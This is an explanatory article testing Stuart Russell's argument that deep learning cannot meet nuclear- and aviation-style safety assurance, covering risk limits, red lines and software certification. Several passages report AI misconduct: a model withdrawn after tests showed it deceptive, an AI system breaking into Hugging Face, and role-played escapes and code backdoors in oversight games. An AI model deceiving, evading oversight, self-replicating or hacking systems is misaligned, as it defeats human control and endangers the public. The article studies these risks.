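# Can deep learning be shown to be safe enough? The argument from nuclear and aviation standards, and the replies

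## The claim and the ideas behind it

Deep learning is a method of making software by training large networks of adjustable numbers on data, so that a network learns its behaviour from examples instead of having it written by hand. It underlies image recognition, speech recognition and the large language models inside chatbots and coding agents. Makers of nuclear reactors and passenger aircraft have to satisfy a regulator that a disaster is improbable enough before the public is exposed to any risk. Some AI researchers want the same requirement to apply to the most powerful AI systems, and they doubt that deep learning can meet it. The best known is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

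### What training does

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in text or an image as numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs other numbers. In a language model, these represent the probability of each possible next word. The output depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers used as multipliers in the calculation. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. To train a language model, a program gives it a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction. The program repeats this an enormous number of times.

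In an interview with CNN (2023), Russell asked a lay audience to picture a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion links that are each tuned on 20 or 30 trillion words. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he refers to quintillions or more of "small random adjustments". He uses "random" loosely, since training uses calculus to choose the direction of each adjustment, and chance comes in mainly through the starting values and the order of the data.

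A chatbot then trains on conversations between two paid participants, one asking questions and the other playing the machine. Next, people rank candidate answers, and training shifts the parameters towards the kind of answer they prefer. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers choose the data, the network's structure and the scoring method, but nobody writes a rule such as "never explain how to make a toxin" into the network. When the system explains it anyway, there is no faulty line to repair, so the developers train it further and check again. Russell says the feedback stage reduces bad answers, "although not to zero".

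Russell told the Estonian public broadcaster, in ERR's *TI pioneer*, that people build software this way because ordinary programs are very hard to train. A small change to a program usually breaks it, so it can't be improved through millions of tiny steps. A network tolerates tiny changes and can get slightly better with each. The drawback is that no individual number in it needs to mean anything to a human reader, which is why these networks are commonly called black boxes. In Russell's usage, the term doesn't imply secrecy, since anyone with the file can inspect every parameter, but the inspection explains very little.

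### Assurance, failure rate, specification

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, based on evidence that others can check. A system can be safe without assurance, as when a bridge that nobody has inspected stands for a century. Russell's argument is about assurance, so it could be sound even if every AI system now in use turned out to be harmless.

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation or per use. If the rate is a constant $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of at least one failure in $T$ hours is $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$, which is close to $\lambda T$ when $\lambda T$ is small. At one failure per million hours, a single machine has about a 1 per cent chance of failing over 10,000 hours, and a thousand such machines running for 10,000 hours each should produce about ten failures in total. Software runs in many copies at once, so when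 a harm cannot be reversed, the risk that matters is the chance of even one failure across all the copies.

Neither idea means anything until somebody says what counts as a failure. A specification does this by stating precisely what a system must do or must never do. "Returns the correct product of any two whole numbers" is a specification, but "is safe" is too vague to be one. In the Handelsblatt interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (January 2026), Russell said that AI companies must prove their systems safe and beneficial, but conceded that "safe" is hard to define exactly for AI and fairly easy to define for an aircraft. He therefore proposes specifying a few plainly unacceptable acts, which he calls red lines, instead of defining safety in general.

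### The argument, step by step

Russell has made the case in testimony, talks and interviews, with changes of emphasis. Its steps are set out in order below, with the later sections that test each one in brackets.

1. Some of the harms at issue, up to human extinction, are so large that society should accept them only at a very low probability, and someone must state that probability. (Deciding what must not happen, and how rarely.)
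2. The developer must show that the system stays within the limit. Nobody else has to show that it does not. (How software is certified for aircraft and reactors; Whether people, medicines and institutions meet the same standard.)
3. Showing this requires either understanding how the system works or proving something about what it will do. (Estimating a failure rate from tests and from use; When the conditions of use cannot be listed in advance.)
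4. Nobody can do either for today's large networks. (Looking inside the network; Proving properties of a network, or guarding it; Judging a safety case for a frontier model.)
5. Developers should therefore not release them, and the field should build AI another way. (Building AI from parts whose meaning is known; Guarantees relative to a model of the world; The cost of requiring AI that can be assured.)

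Russell has made the demand for a stated limit on risk most clearly in his recent remarks. At an AI summit in February 2026, he told governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", NDTV reported. In pre-trial testimony from December 2025, quoted by PC Gamer, he said he wanted confidence that the extinction risk from AI is no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards.

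He bases the burden of proof on ordinary regulation. In his Senate testimony, he lists nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as risky products that governments have regulated with reasonable success. He identifies a principle common to all of them, that the provider must show the product meets specified criteria before selling it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he told the senators.

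The argument depends most on step 3, which Russell supports with the history of AI. He says that for most of that history, AI was analytical. Researchers broke intelligence down into parts, described each part mathematically, built it, and combined the parts into a working system, much as aeronautical and nuclear engineers do. They could usually predict how the system would behave and whether a given change to the design would improve it. End-to-end training replaced this with one large circuit that goes straight from input to output. With the older approach, researchers could use evidence about the components, plus knowledge of how they fit together, to draw conclusions about the whole system. The single circuit has no such components to reason from, so researchers can only observe how the whole system behaves.

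Watching a system perform well can mislead us about how safe it is. The testimony's best example comes from Russell's research group, which studied programs for the board game Go rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average human could beat them with an odd but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent. The programs' excellent record was no evidence of how they would play in positions of that sort. This is a good reason to distrust a record, but it doesn't establish step 3, because there is a third way to show that a failure is rare, which is to run the system a very large number of times under realistic conditions and count the failures. That requires no understanding of the system and no proof. Much of the argument depends on whether such testing can ever establish the very low probabilities in step 1, which is a question of arithmetic.

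The conclusion also contains two claims, and the steps before it support only the first. The first is that a system stays off the market if its developer must show that it is safe and cannot. The second is that building AI another way would help, which requires another kind of AI that can be shown to be safe and is also worth having. Russell was modest about this second claim in his testimony. He listed well-founded AI, meaning systems composed of parts whose meaning people understand, among the methods for making AI safe by design, but he told the senators that nobody yet knew how to write a standard template for safe AI like those for nuclear power designs. In the meantime, he asked for something milder than step 5. Systems would have to meet basic requirements, such as no self-replication and no breaking into other computers, and those that violated them would be removed from the market.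 He described these requirements as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

A year later, in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to other safety researchers, Russell (2024) put it more bluntly. He called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it treats AI systems as given, like an alien spaceship that has landed and now has to be made harmless. The task, he said, is to "make safe AI". (The slogan is a little older and gave a London Futurists podcast episode its title, *Don't try to make AI safe*.) Companies complain that they cannot comply with a rule requiring high-confidence statements about safety. Russell replied that this is a consequence of the technology they chose, and illustrated the point with a fable about an aviation industry that bred giant birds.

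He said in the talk that if researchers do their job right, "we don't have to do any testing", because the system will be safe by construction. This goes further than the engineering he admires. Aircraft makers analyse a design in great detail and then still test it, partly to find out whether the analysis was right.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Deep learning cannot be shown to be safe" can mean that nobody has shown it yet, that nobody can show it with the methods now available, or that nobody ever could. People confuse these three claims, which need quite different evidence.

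"Not yet shown" is a claim about what has been demonstrated so far, so a developer could refute it tomorrow by producing a case that independent experts accept. It is also enough for half of step 5, because if the burden lies with the developer, a missing demonstration keeps the system off the market, whatever the reason. Russell asked for no more than this in his most recent full statement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its progress, and NDTV asked Russell what he thought. He compared merely slowing down to heading for a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track", which a company may cross only when it demonstrates that its system has the necessary safety properties, as with aeroplanes and medicines. (Medicines are an awkward example for him, since regulators approve some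 on the basis of trials without knowing how the drugs work.) He also asked for "cast-iron guarantees" that nobody can build, let alone deploy, a system that humans would lose control of, so the barrier would have to come well before the point of sale.

A few weeks later, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because test results showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said. But his rule goes much further than current practice, because it would also hold back a model with clean test results until somebody had positive evidence that it was safe.

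In the 2024 talk, Russell claimed that deep learning cannot be shown to be safe enough with present methods. He said that the companies had chosen a technology "about which it's impossible to make high confidence statements". Taken literally, this might mean that it can never be shown to be safe enough. His testimony reads more like a report on the state of the art: researchers have published hundreds of papers probing the insides of language models, and the field resembles neuroscience with better instruments. A claim about present methods has to be checked method by method, and it can go out of date.

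Worden's *AI and World Models* (2026) gives the clearest statement of the "never" position. Worden says engineers trust a device because they have a theory of it that is simple enough to reason with, and tests confirm that theory. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it stays on its rails, so nobody needs to predict what it would do off them. He contrasts this with a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking them up in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, Worden says, the tests show only that it handles those 120 cases, because the only theory of the program is the table itself. He argues that the same is true of a large network, whose theory is a catalogue of billions of connection weights. The only way to predict what the network will do is to run it, and he says that future engineers, or even a superintelligence, could do no better.

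This argument does not rule out a short theory of a trained network, because a system with many parts can still have one. A full description of a litre of gas would also be hopelessly long, but physicists predict its pressure from two or three quantities. Unlike the table, a trained network copes with many inputs that were not in its training data, which suggests that there is some regularity inside it to find. Whether people can find it, and state it precisely enough to bound a catastrophic risk, is an open empirical question. The verdict on testing is also too harsh. If the 120 multiplications were a random sample of the ones users will ask for, passing them all puts the failure rate below about 2.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That is far from aviation standards, but it is some evidence. Worden also allows that a neural network can be part of a safe system, provided that an outer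 device, which engineers do understand, can veto what the network does. So his argument, if it works, rules out assurance only for a network without such a device.

### Who else holds it

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro insist most strongly on proof. Their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems*, calls mathematical proof the only path to controllable general-purpose AI. They are also more hopeful than Russell about neural networks. They expect advanced AI to help extract what a trained network has learned and to help verify the result. Under their plan, deep learning remains useful for discovery, even if nobody should trust the trained networks themselves.

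Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, accepts the worry but proposes a different remedy, a "Scientist AI" that takes no actions in the world. As Worden describes it, the system forms hypotheses, weighs them against evidence and estimates the probability that an action proposed by another AI would do harm, so that it can serve as a guardrail. It produces a probability rather than the mathematical proof that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

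A larger group accepts only the first half of the argument. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 *Science* paper that Bengio and Russell co-wrote with others, says that developers of the most capable systems should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, and cites aviation and medical devices as precedents. It does not say that deep learning cannot meet this standard. It asks companies and governments to spend far more on safety research, which would make little sense if all its authors thought the standard was impossible to meet.

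David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks and has since left the company, also wants AI laboratories to work like the aviation and nuclear industries, but he takes a different lesson from them. According to the account of his essay in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he asks for redundant layers of safeguards and careful planning, so that an inevitable human mistake does not end in disaster. The article does not mention any call for mathematical proof or for abandoning neural networks.

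## Deciding what must not happen, and how rarely

A usable limit on risk specifies an event and how often it may happen. Russell has proposed such limits for AI several times, usually by comparison with nuclear power, and he often ends with a ratio showing how many times more dangerous AI is than it should be. The ratios he gave between December 2025 and February 2026 ranged from 100,000 to 50 million, so the calculation needs to be redone.

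### Russell's numbers

In December 2025, Russell told the journalist Damian Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be one in 100 million to one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The New World's *Germansplaining* reports that in Munich a month later he put the meltdown limit at one in a million a year, kept one in 100 million for extinction, and said that AI was off by a factor of 10 million. In New Delhi in February, he again put the meltdown limit at one in ten million, this time for European plants, and said that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million" (Mint, 2026).

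Each multiple is the chance of extinction from AI divided by the acceptable chance, so multiplying it by the acceptable chance gives the chance of extinction he must have assumed.

| Occasion | Extinction limit | Russell's multiple | Chance of extinction implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitworth, December 2025 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.1% |
| Munich, January 2026 (The New World) | 1 in 100 million | 10 million | 10% |
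| New Delhi, February 2026 (Mint) | 1 in 100 million (assumed) | 10 to 50 million | 10% to 50% |

Mint's report gives no extinction limit, so the last row uses the one from Munich. Russell can't have divided by the meltdown limit of one in ten million, because ten million times that limit is a certainty and fifty million times it is a probability of 500 per cent. The first row is also odd, because its multiple implies a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the estimates from company heads listed in Whitworth's article are all at least a hundred times higher (25 per cent from Amodei, 20 from Elon Musk and 10 from Google's Sundar Pichai).

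A bigger problem is that reactor limits are yearly, while most of the AI estimates come with no period at all. A 25 per cent chance of extinction could cover the next decade or the rest of history. If a total chance $P$ builds up evenly over $T$ years, the yearly chance is

$$p = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/T}.$$

For 25 per cent over 20 years, $p$ is about 1.4 per cent a year, which is 1.4 million times a limit of one in 100 million a year, or 14 million times a limit of one in a billion. Ten per cent over the same period is about 500,000 times the looser limit. Russell also says that engineers at the leading companies have told him 60 or 70 per cent, and 65 per cent over 20 years is about 5 million times the looser limit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is unusual in having given a period with his estimate. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports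 Hubinger's personal estimate as more than 10 per cent within a decade, which is over a million times the looser limit.

Spreading the allowed risk evenly across years is also a guess. If most of the danger comes when somebody first switches on a system far more capable than people, a limit per launch makes more sense than a limit per year.

The estimates also refer to different events. Whitworth describes Amodei's 25 per cent as the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity, which need not mean extinction. All these percentages are opinions. Nobody has counted failures or derived the figures from a model that others could check, and Russell's engineers are unnamed people he happened to talk to. In a podcast in the summer of 2026, quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell gave the range as "10, 20, 25, even 50%", depending on whom you ask. The mathematician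 Timothy Gowers, who joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute and read up on the subject, says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

The multiples deserve very little trust, but the direction of the comparison is hard to dispute. Over 20 years, a limit of one in 100 million a year allows a total chance of one in five million. Someone who thinks the company heads are wildly alarmist, and puts the total at 0.1 per cent, is still estimating a risk 5,000 times the limit. To say that AI meets Russell's limit, you have to be about 99.99998 per cent sure that it will be harmless over that period, and nobody has published grounds for being that sure.

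### Where such limits come from

US reactor rules are looser than Russell's figures. In its 1986 safety policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said it wanted reasonable assurance that no American plant would have a severe core damage accident, in which the fuel badly overheats, but it set no numerical limit. According to an NRC (1997) staff paper, one commissioner separately suggested one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the Commission's advisory committee proposed the same figure in 1987 as a subsidiary objective. Kadak (2008) taught that figure to nuclear engineering students at MIT. It is 100 times looser than the meltdown limit Russell gave in Munich and 1,000 times looser than the one he gave in New Delhi. Russell may have meant a large release of radioactivity, which has a separate regulatory target and is rarer than core damage because the containment building usually holds.

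The Commission also warned its staff that too many quantitative guidelines would make the policy "overly prescriptive", according to an NRC (1999) paper, and later told them to state that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Russell describes a stricter rule in his essay *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, which a hostile blogger has reprinted with interjections as *Red Lines*. He writes that operators must prove that the expected time to core damage exceeds a stipulated minimum. In the American case, the minimum is closer to a target that prompts analysis and informs a judgement.

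The figures come from comparing a new risk with the risks people already run. Kadak sets the core damage goal beside a list of yearly chances of death: 15 in 100,000 from motor vehicles, 40 in 100,000 for firefighters, and 1,900 in 100,000 for presidents of the United States. Under the 1986 policy, a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Engineers work backwards from that limit to a tolerable frequency of core damage.

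Aviation regulators started from the crash record. When they wrote their guidance for large aircraft, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs had to do no worse, so the regulators set a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all system failures together. They assumed that about a hundred different failures could destroy an aircraft, and divided the limit by a hundred. The resulting limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators judge the software inside those systems by how its makers developed it. An airliner flying 3,000 hours a year at the combined limit would have about a one in 3,000 chance per year of a catastrophic system failure, which is looser than the reactor goal. Quoting "the aviation standard" without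 saying which one can mislead badly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit of one in 100,000 per hour, but that is a fatality rate for flying, and it is 10,000 times higher than the design figure.

Neither method directly gives a limit for extinction. Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is roughly the rate at which asteroids as large as the one that ended the dinosaurs hit the Earth, which fits the asteroid comparison in his pre-trial testimony. For any one person, the risk is 15,000 times smaller than the risk from motor vehicles, but across eight billion people it comes to 80 expected deaths a year. In a conversation Gilman recounts in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell says Chernobyl killed around 4,000 people. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors had a one in ten million chance of such an accident each year, they would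 cause 0.16 expected deaths a year. By this measure, Russell's extinction limit is 500 times more lenient than his meltdown limit, even without counting the people who would have been born later. His number is better read as a sensible order of magnitude than as the result of a calculation.

Risk limits also depend on who benefits and who has agreed to the risk. Firefighters knowingly accept a high risk for pay. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1 per cent risk of killing you and your family. You can refuse the offer, but the world's population has no such choice when a company trains a dangerous model. This is a reason to set the limit well below the risk people accept for themselves.

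A limit for the whole world also has to be divided, as the aviation regulators divided theirs. If ten companies each release ten systems a year, a limit of one in 100 million a year leaves one in ten billion for each system.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark wants companies to calculate the risk themselves. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, call this risk the Compton constant and define it as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly supported the first atomic bomb test in 1945 after estimating a very small chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and put his estimate below 3 in 100,000. dev.ua puts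 it at slightly less than one in 3 million, about 90 times smaller, so Compton's figure may itself be invented.

The definition does settle the question of units. If $p_c$ is the chance of failure each time humans try to bring a new superhuman system under control, and they have to do this once every $\tau$ years, the chance of still being in control after $t$ years is

$$P(t) = (1 - p_c)^{t/\tau}.$$

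With one attempt a year and $p_c$ at 10 per cent, the chance of still being in control falls to a half after about six and a half years. With $p_c$ at one in 100 million, that takes 69 million years. Halving the rate of attempts would double either time.

To begin estimating $p_c$, Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or contain another, the Houdini. The games were the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, hiding a backdoor in a computer program, and a role-played escape from an AI company. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. From curves fitted to these scores, they estimated how often a chain of supervisors, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, would succeed against a system 400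 points more capable overall than the first supervisor. The estimated success rates were 9.4 per cent for the escape game, 10.0 for backdoors, 13.5 for Mafia and 51.7 for debate, where a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These are failure rates of around 50 to 90 per cent, and PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated a 90 per cent likelihood that highly advanced AI could threaten humanity. But the Houdinis misbehaved because the experimenters told them to, and another language model decided whether they had escaped. Engels and colleagues say that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and that only more realistic tests would give an estimate of the real constant. They note that experts' guesses run from Yann LeCun's "negligibly small" to Geoffrey Hinton's view that loss of control is the likely outcome. The games don't narrow that range yet. The physicists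 of 1945 could at least calculate how fast burning air would lose its heat, but nobody has a comparable theory of an AI system getting out of control.

### Red lines

Extinction is easy to recognise, but regulators can't use it as the event that triggers action because nobody would be left to enforce the rules. Reactor regulators watch for core damage because it is a definite physical state that comes before most of the harm to the public. AI regulators need a similar warning state, and Russell concedes that "safe" is too vague to define one. Forecasting how a disaster would happen is no easier. When NDTV asked Russell what losing control might look like, he answered that chimpanzees could not have described how humans might wipe them out.

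The red lines proposed in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), a submission to a US Senate forum, include self-replication, breaking into computer systems, revealing classified information and defaming real people. Systems that crossed these lines would be removed from the market. This would apply to open-source models too, and every copy would have to carry code that lets the regulator shut it down. "It puts the existential risk on the company," Russell told an audience in 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

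Russell and eight co-authors developed the idea in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). A good red line is clear enough to measure, marks conduct that nearly everyone finds unacceptable, and applies everywhere. It should also be hard to satisfy just by filtering the output, because red lines are partly meant to force developers to build systems whose behaviour they can predict. Russell and his co-authors list nine candidates, adding physical attacks, impersonating a human and unauthorised surveillance, among others, and admit that several do not meet these criteria.

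Some breaches would be easier for software to detect than others. In the essay reprinted in *Red Lines*, Russell says that self-replication is fairly easy to define and to check for, at least when a system tries to copy itself to another machine. It gets harder if the system persuades a person to do the copying. Methods that already catch human hackers would catch ordinary break-ins, but a new kind of attack might be discovered only afterwards, if at all.

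Advice on biological weapons is hard to define exactly, because whether an answer helps depends on what the user already knows. Russell suggests asking whether the user is more capable of deploying a weapon after the conversation than before, but recognises that someone could get round this by asking several models for a little help each. Defamation law and the list of groups protected from discrimination both differ between countries. Defamation is also difficult because, as the blogger points out, a system that summarises the news has to report false attacks that politicians make on each other. Russell says a second AI system could approximate the judgement of a reasonable person in these vaguer cases. If that system is also a neural network, someone then has to show that it is reliable.

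A clear definition of a breach makes one easy to recognise but doesn't prevent it. In July 2026, as Gardels recounts, an OpenAI system broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. This was clearly a breach, as breaking into computers had been on Russell's list since 2023. Beyond detection, Russell wants a proof that the system will not cross the line whatever input it receives. That is stricter than the reactor rule he compares it to, which allows core damage at a low frequency. He accepts that current language models cannot be shown to comply but, as with his other demands, doesn't count that as an excuse.

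*Smokey, this is not 'Nam*, an online essay, objects that AI deployment is gradual, with developers giving their systems slightly broader permissions each month while people keep expecting a moment to sound the alarm. The objection is fair for lines such as "too much autonomy". It is weaker against a ban on copying or hacking, which are identifiable acts, though each small increase in permissions makes them easier. A public appeal quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

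### Numbers nobody can measure

Suppose a regulator did set a limit of one in 100 million a year. No developer could observe an event that rare, so it would have to estimate the risk by multiplying a series of guesses, already knowing what answer it needed. The result would look like engineering but might be worse than admitting "we don't know". The blogger doubts that officials could police this, and says a regulator reading a developer's proof would lose track of the argument after a dozen pages.

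Russell replies that how a risk estimate was calculated matters more than the final figure. Reactor engineers use fault trees, diagrams that start from core damage and trace back every combination of component failures that could lead to it. If each of two backup tubes fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. A regulator can ask whether the same factory made both. If one failure in 20 comes from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of steel, both fail about once in 20,000 uses, fifty times as often. He makes the same point about medicines, where a regulator can ask whether the results of a trial on adults apply to children.

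This is a good answer for reactors, where the tree has branches and there are decades of records on valves and pumps. It doesn't help with a chief executive's estimate of 25 per cent, which has no calculation behind it to question. A developer that tried to draw the tree for a large language model would soon reach a box marked "the network does something unexpected", with no parts inside to which it could assign a failure rate. That box is still useful to a regulator, which can refuse a licence because of it without deciding whether the true risk is 25 per cent or one in a million.

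## How software is certified for aircraft and reactors

Aircraft engineers also draw fault trees in which one box, the software, has no measured failure rate. Regulators require a demonstrated probability of failure for parts that wear out or break, but for the programs that fly the aircraft they accept evidence about how carefully people specified, wrote and checked the code. This differs from Russell's comparison, which suggests that regulators demand a demonstrated probability for everything that could bring an aircraft down.

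### Dividing an aircraft's failure budget

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and sorts them by severity. A failure that significantly adds to the crew's workload may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. One that could kill a few people may happen about once in ten million flight hours. Only failures that could destroy the aircraft have to meet the limit of one in a billion flight hours.

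No single fault may cause a catastrophe, so designers ensure that at least two faults would have to coincide. As with a reactor's backup tubes, multiplying the probabilities only works if the faults are independent, and software faults often aren't. Three computers running the same program protect an aircraft against a burnt-out chip, but not against a programming mistake, because all three will go wrong in the same way at the same moment. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini describe software as pure design. It doesn't wear out, and every failure goes back to an error that somebody made. Software has no equivalent of the decades of records on how often a type of pump breaks.

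Engineers traditionally caught design errors by testing a system in every state. The FAA accepts that this is impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list all the states or run that many tests. It instead allows process-based certification through "development assurance", a disciplined process of specifying, building and checking that gets stricter as the possible harm gets worse. The FAA also considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible, so it leaves them out of the safety calculation and relies on specialists to judge whether a pilot would notice a warning and respond in time.

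Leaving software out of a reliability calculation can distort the rest of it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of one in 100,000 and the backup one in 100. Some engineers assign the program an absurdly small failure rate, such as $10^{-31}$. The total is then one in 100,000, all of it from C, so they work on improving C. If the evidence only justifies one in 100 for the program, the program and backup together contribute one in 10,000. The total is then eleven times higher, and improving C would barely reduce it.

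### One requirement, from start to finish

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178, which industry and regulators first wrote together. Its B version dates from December 1992 and the current C version from December 2011, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*. Each program gets a level, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives the developer has to meet, and the European regulator's guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, tells applicants to satisfy all of them. A developer can do so without stating how often the program will fail.

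An invented example is a program that controls thrust reversers, which redirect a jet engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Deploying them in flight could be catastrophic, so the program is Level A. One requirement might be that the reversers deploy only when the pilot has pulled a lever and the aircraft is on the ground. Reviewers check that this requirement is complete and consistent with the rest of the aircraft's design. Designers then decide how the program will detect that the aircraft is on the ground. If they accept either weight on the wheels or fast-spinning wheels as a sign, the detailed requirement becomes "lever, and (weight or spin)". A programmer turns it into a line of code, and somebody else compares the line with the requirement.

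Testers write their tests from the requirement, and a tool records which parts of the code those tests exercise. This is structural coverage. At Level C, every statement has to run at least once. At Level B, every decision also has to come out both ways. At Level A, the tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, a criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage. Four tests are enough here:

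| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reversers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, 1 and 3 only in the weight, and 3 and 4 only in the spin. A decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n+1$ such tests, while testing every combination would take $2^n$.

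Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(lever and weight) or spin". The faulty program passes all four tests, with full coverage, but it would deploy the reversers during the take-off run, when the wheels are spinning and nobody has touched the lever. A fifth test would catch this, but so would a colleague who compared the line with the requirement. The strictest coverage test in aviation is therefore a fairly weak check on its own, and it relies on people being able to read the code.

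Coverage is most useful for finding gaps. Developers keep a traceability record that links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. If the tests never reach a certain line, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, explains that developers must also show that the finished, executable program satisfies its requirements. It reports that two companies saved time by replacing some of the tests with mathematical proof. The FAA's *AC 20-115C* (2013) states that developers must produce all these records regardless of how closely the agency decides to look.

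### Sizewell B

Nuclear regulators have a somewhat easier problem. A reactor's protection system monitors temperatures, pressures and other readings, and shuts the reactor down if they go outside safe limits. Because it is needed only occasionally, engineers rate it by the probability that it fails when called on. According to Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, this probability could be no more than one in ten million for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor that started up in 1995. The design later proposed for a new British reactor required one in a billion. They found it discouraging that the requirement had become a hundred times stricter without matching progress in showing that a system meets it.

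The software at Sizewell B doesn't have to achieve one failure in ten million demands alone, because a separate hardwired system can also shut the reactor down. Some nuclear protection systems must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. If a computerised system met that figure and an independent backup failed once in 1,000 demands, both would fail together once in ten million demands. This split is an illustration, not the one used in Sizewell B's safety case. A backup without software can't share a programming error with the computers, but the two could still fail together if the engineers had misunderstood the reactor in the same way when designing both.

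Engineers examined the Sizewell B code unusually thoroughly, running what was probably the largest analysis ever done with Malpas, a tool that checks programs without running them. Littlewood and Strigini report that the analysis found some problems, which the engineers said did not affect safety, and that parts of the code were too complex for the tool. Experts had to judge how much the analysis was worth. Ashmore notes that researchers also produced numerical estimates of the software's reliability in the 1990s. The British nuclear industry treats a changed program as a new one, so its reliability has to be demonstrated from scratch.

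Engineers can quantify the reliability of safety software when the program is fairly small, the required reliability is modest, and another system backs it up. Flight-control software has to meet a much stricter target and work continuously.

### Is a good process enough?

Littlewood and Strigini agree that asking for stricter practices in more critical software is a reasonable way to pursue good results, but they object that following those practices doesn't prove a program is as reliable as it needs to be. In their paraphrase, the aviation standard requires a very low failure probability, states that nobody can prove it in practice, and then accepts some other, insufficient method. They concede that some readers called this a caricature. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, sums up the standard approach similarly in his slides *Scientific Certification*: "Because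 we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". Littlewood and Strigini argue that if other risks get numbers, software should too, along with an honest statement of how confident anyone can be in them. When the evidence falls short, society can refuse the system, or it can accept a less stringent requirement and admit that this is a political decision about risk.

There is little evidence that this effort produces better software. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, says nobody has ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development process and the quality of the product. The best company he knew of had 0.04 defects per thousand lines on a 100,000-line smart-card project, or about four in total. *Design for Validation* reports that after certifying the Airbus A320, the first airliner to depend heavily on flight-critical software,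 Britain's head of avionics certification conceded that his authority could not fully verify that software.

Defenders point to the service record. In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby counts no major software-induced disaster in passenger aircraft, trains or nuclear power, though he thinks medical devices may have done less well. The record is impressive after decades of flying, but not perfect. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 made manoeuvres nobody commanded because a software error let it use data from a failed sensor. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* attributes this to testing that had not considered every possible input. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. Checking that software against its requirements would not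 have prevented the crashes, because it did what the requirements specified.

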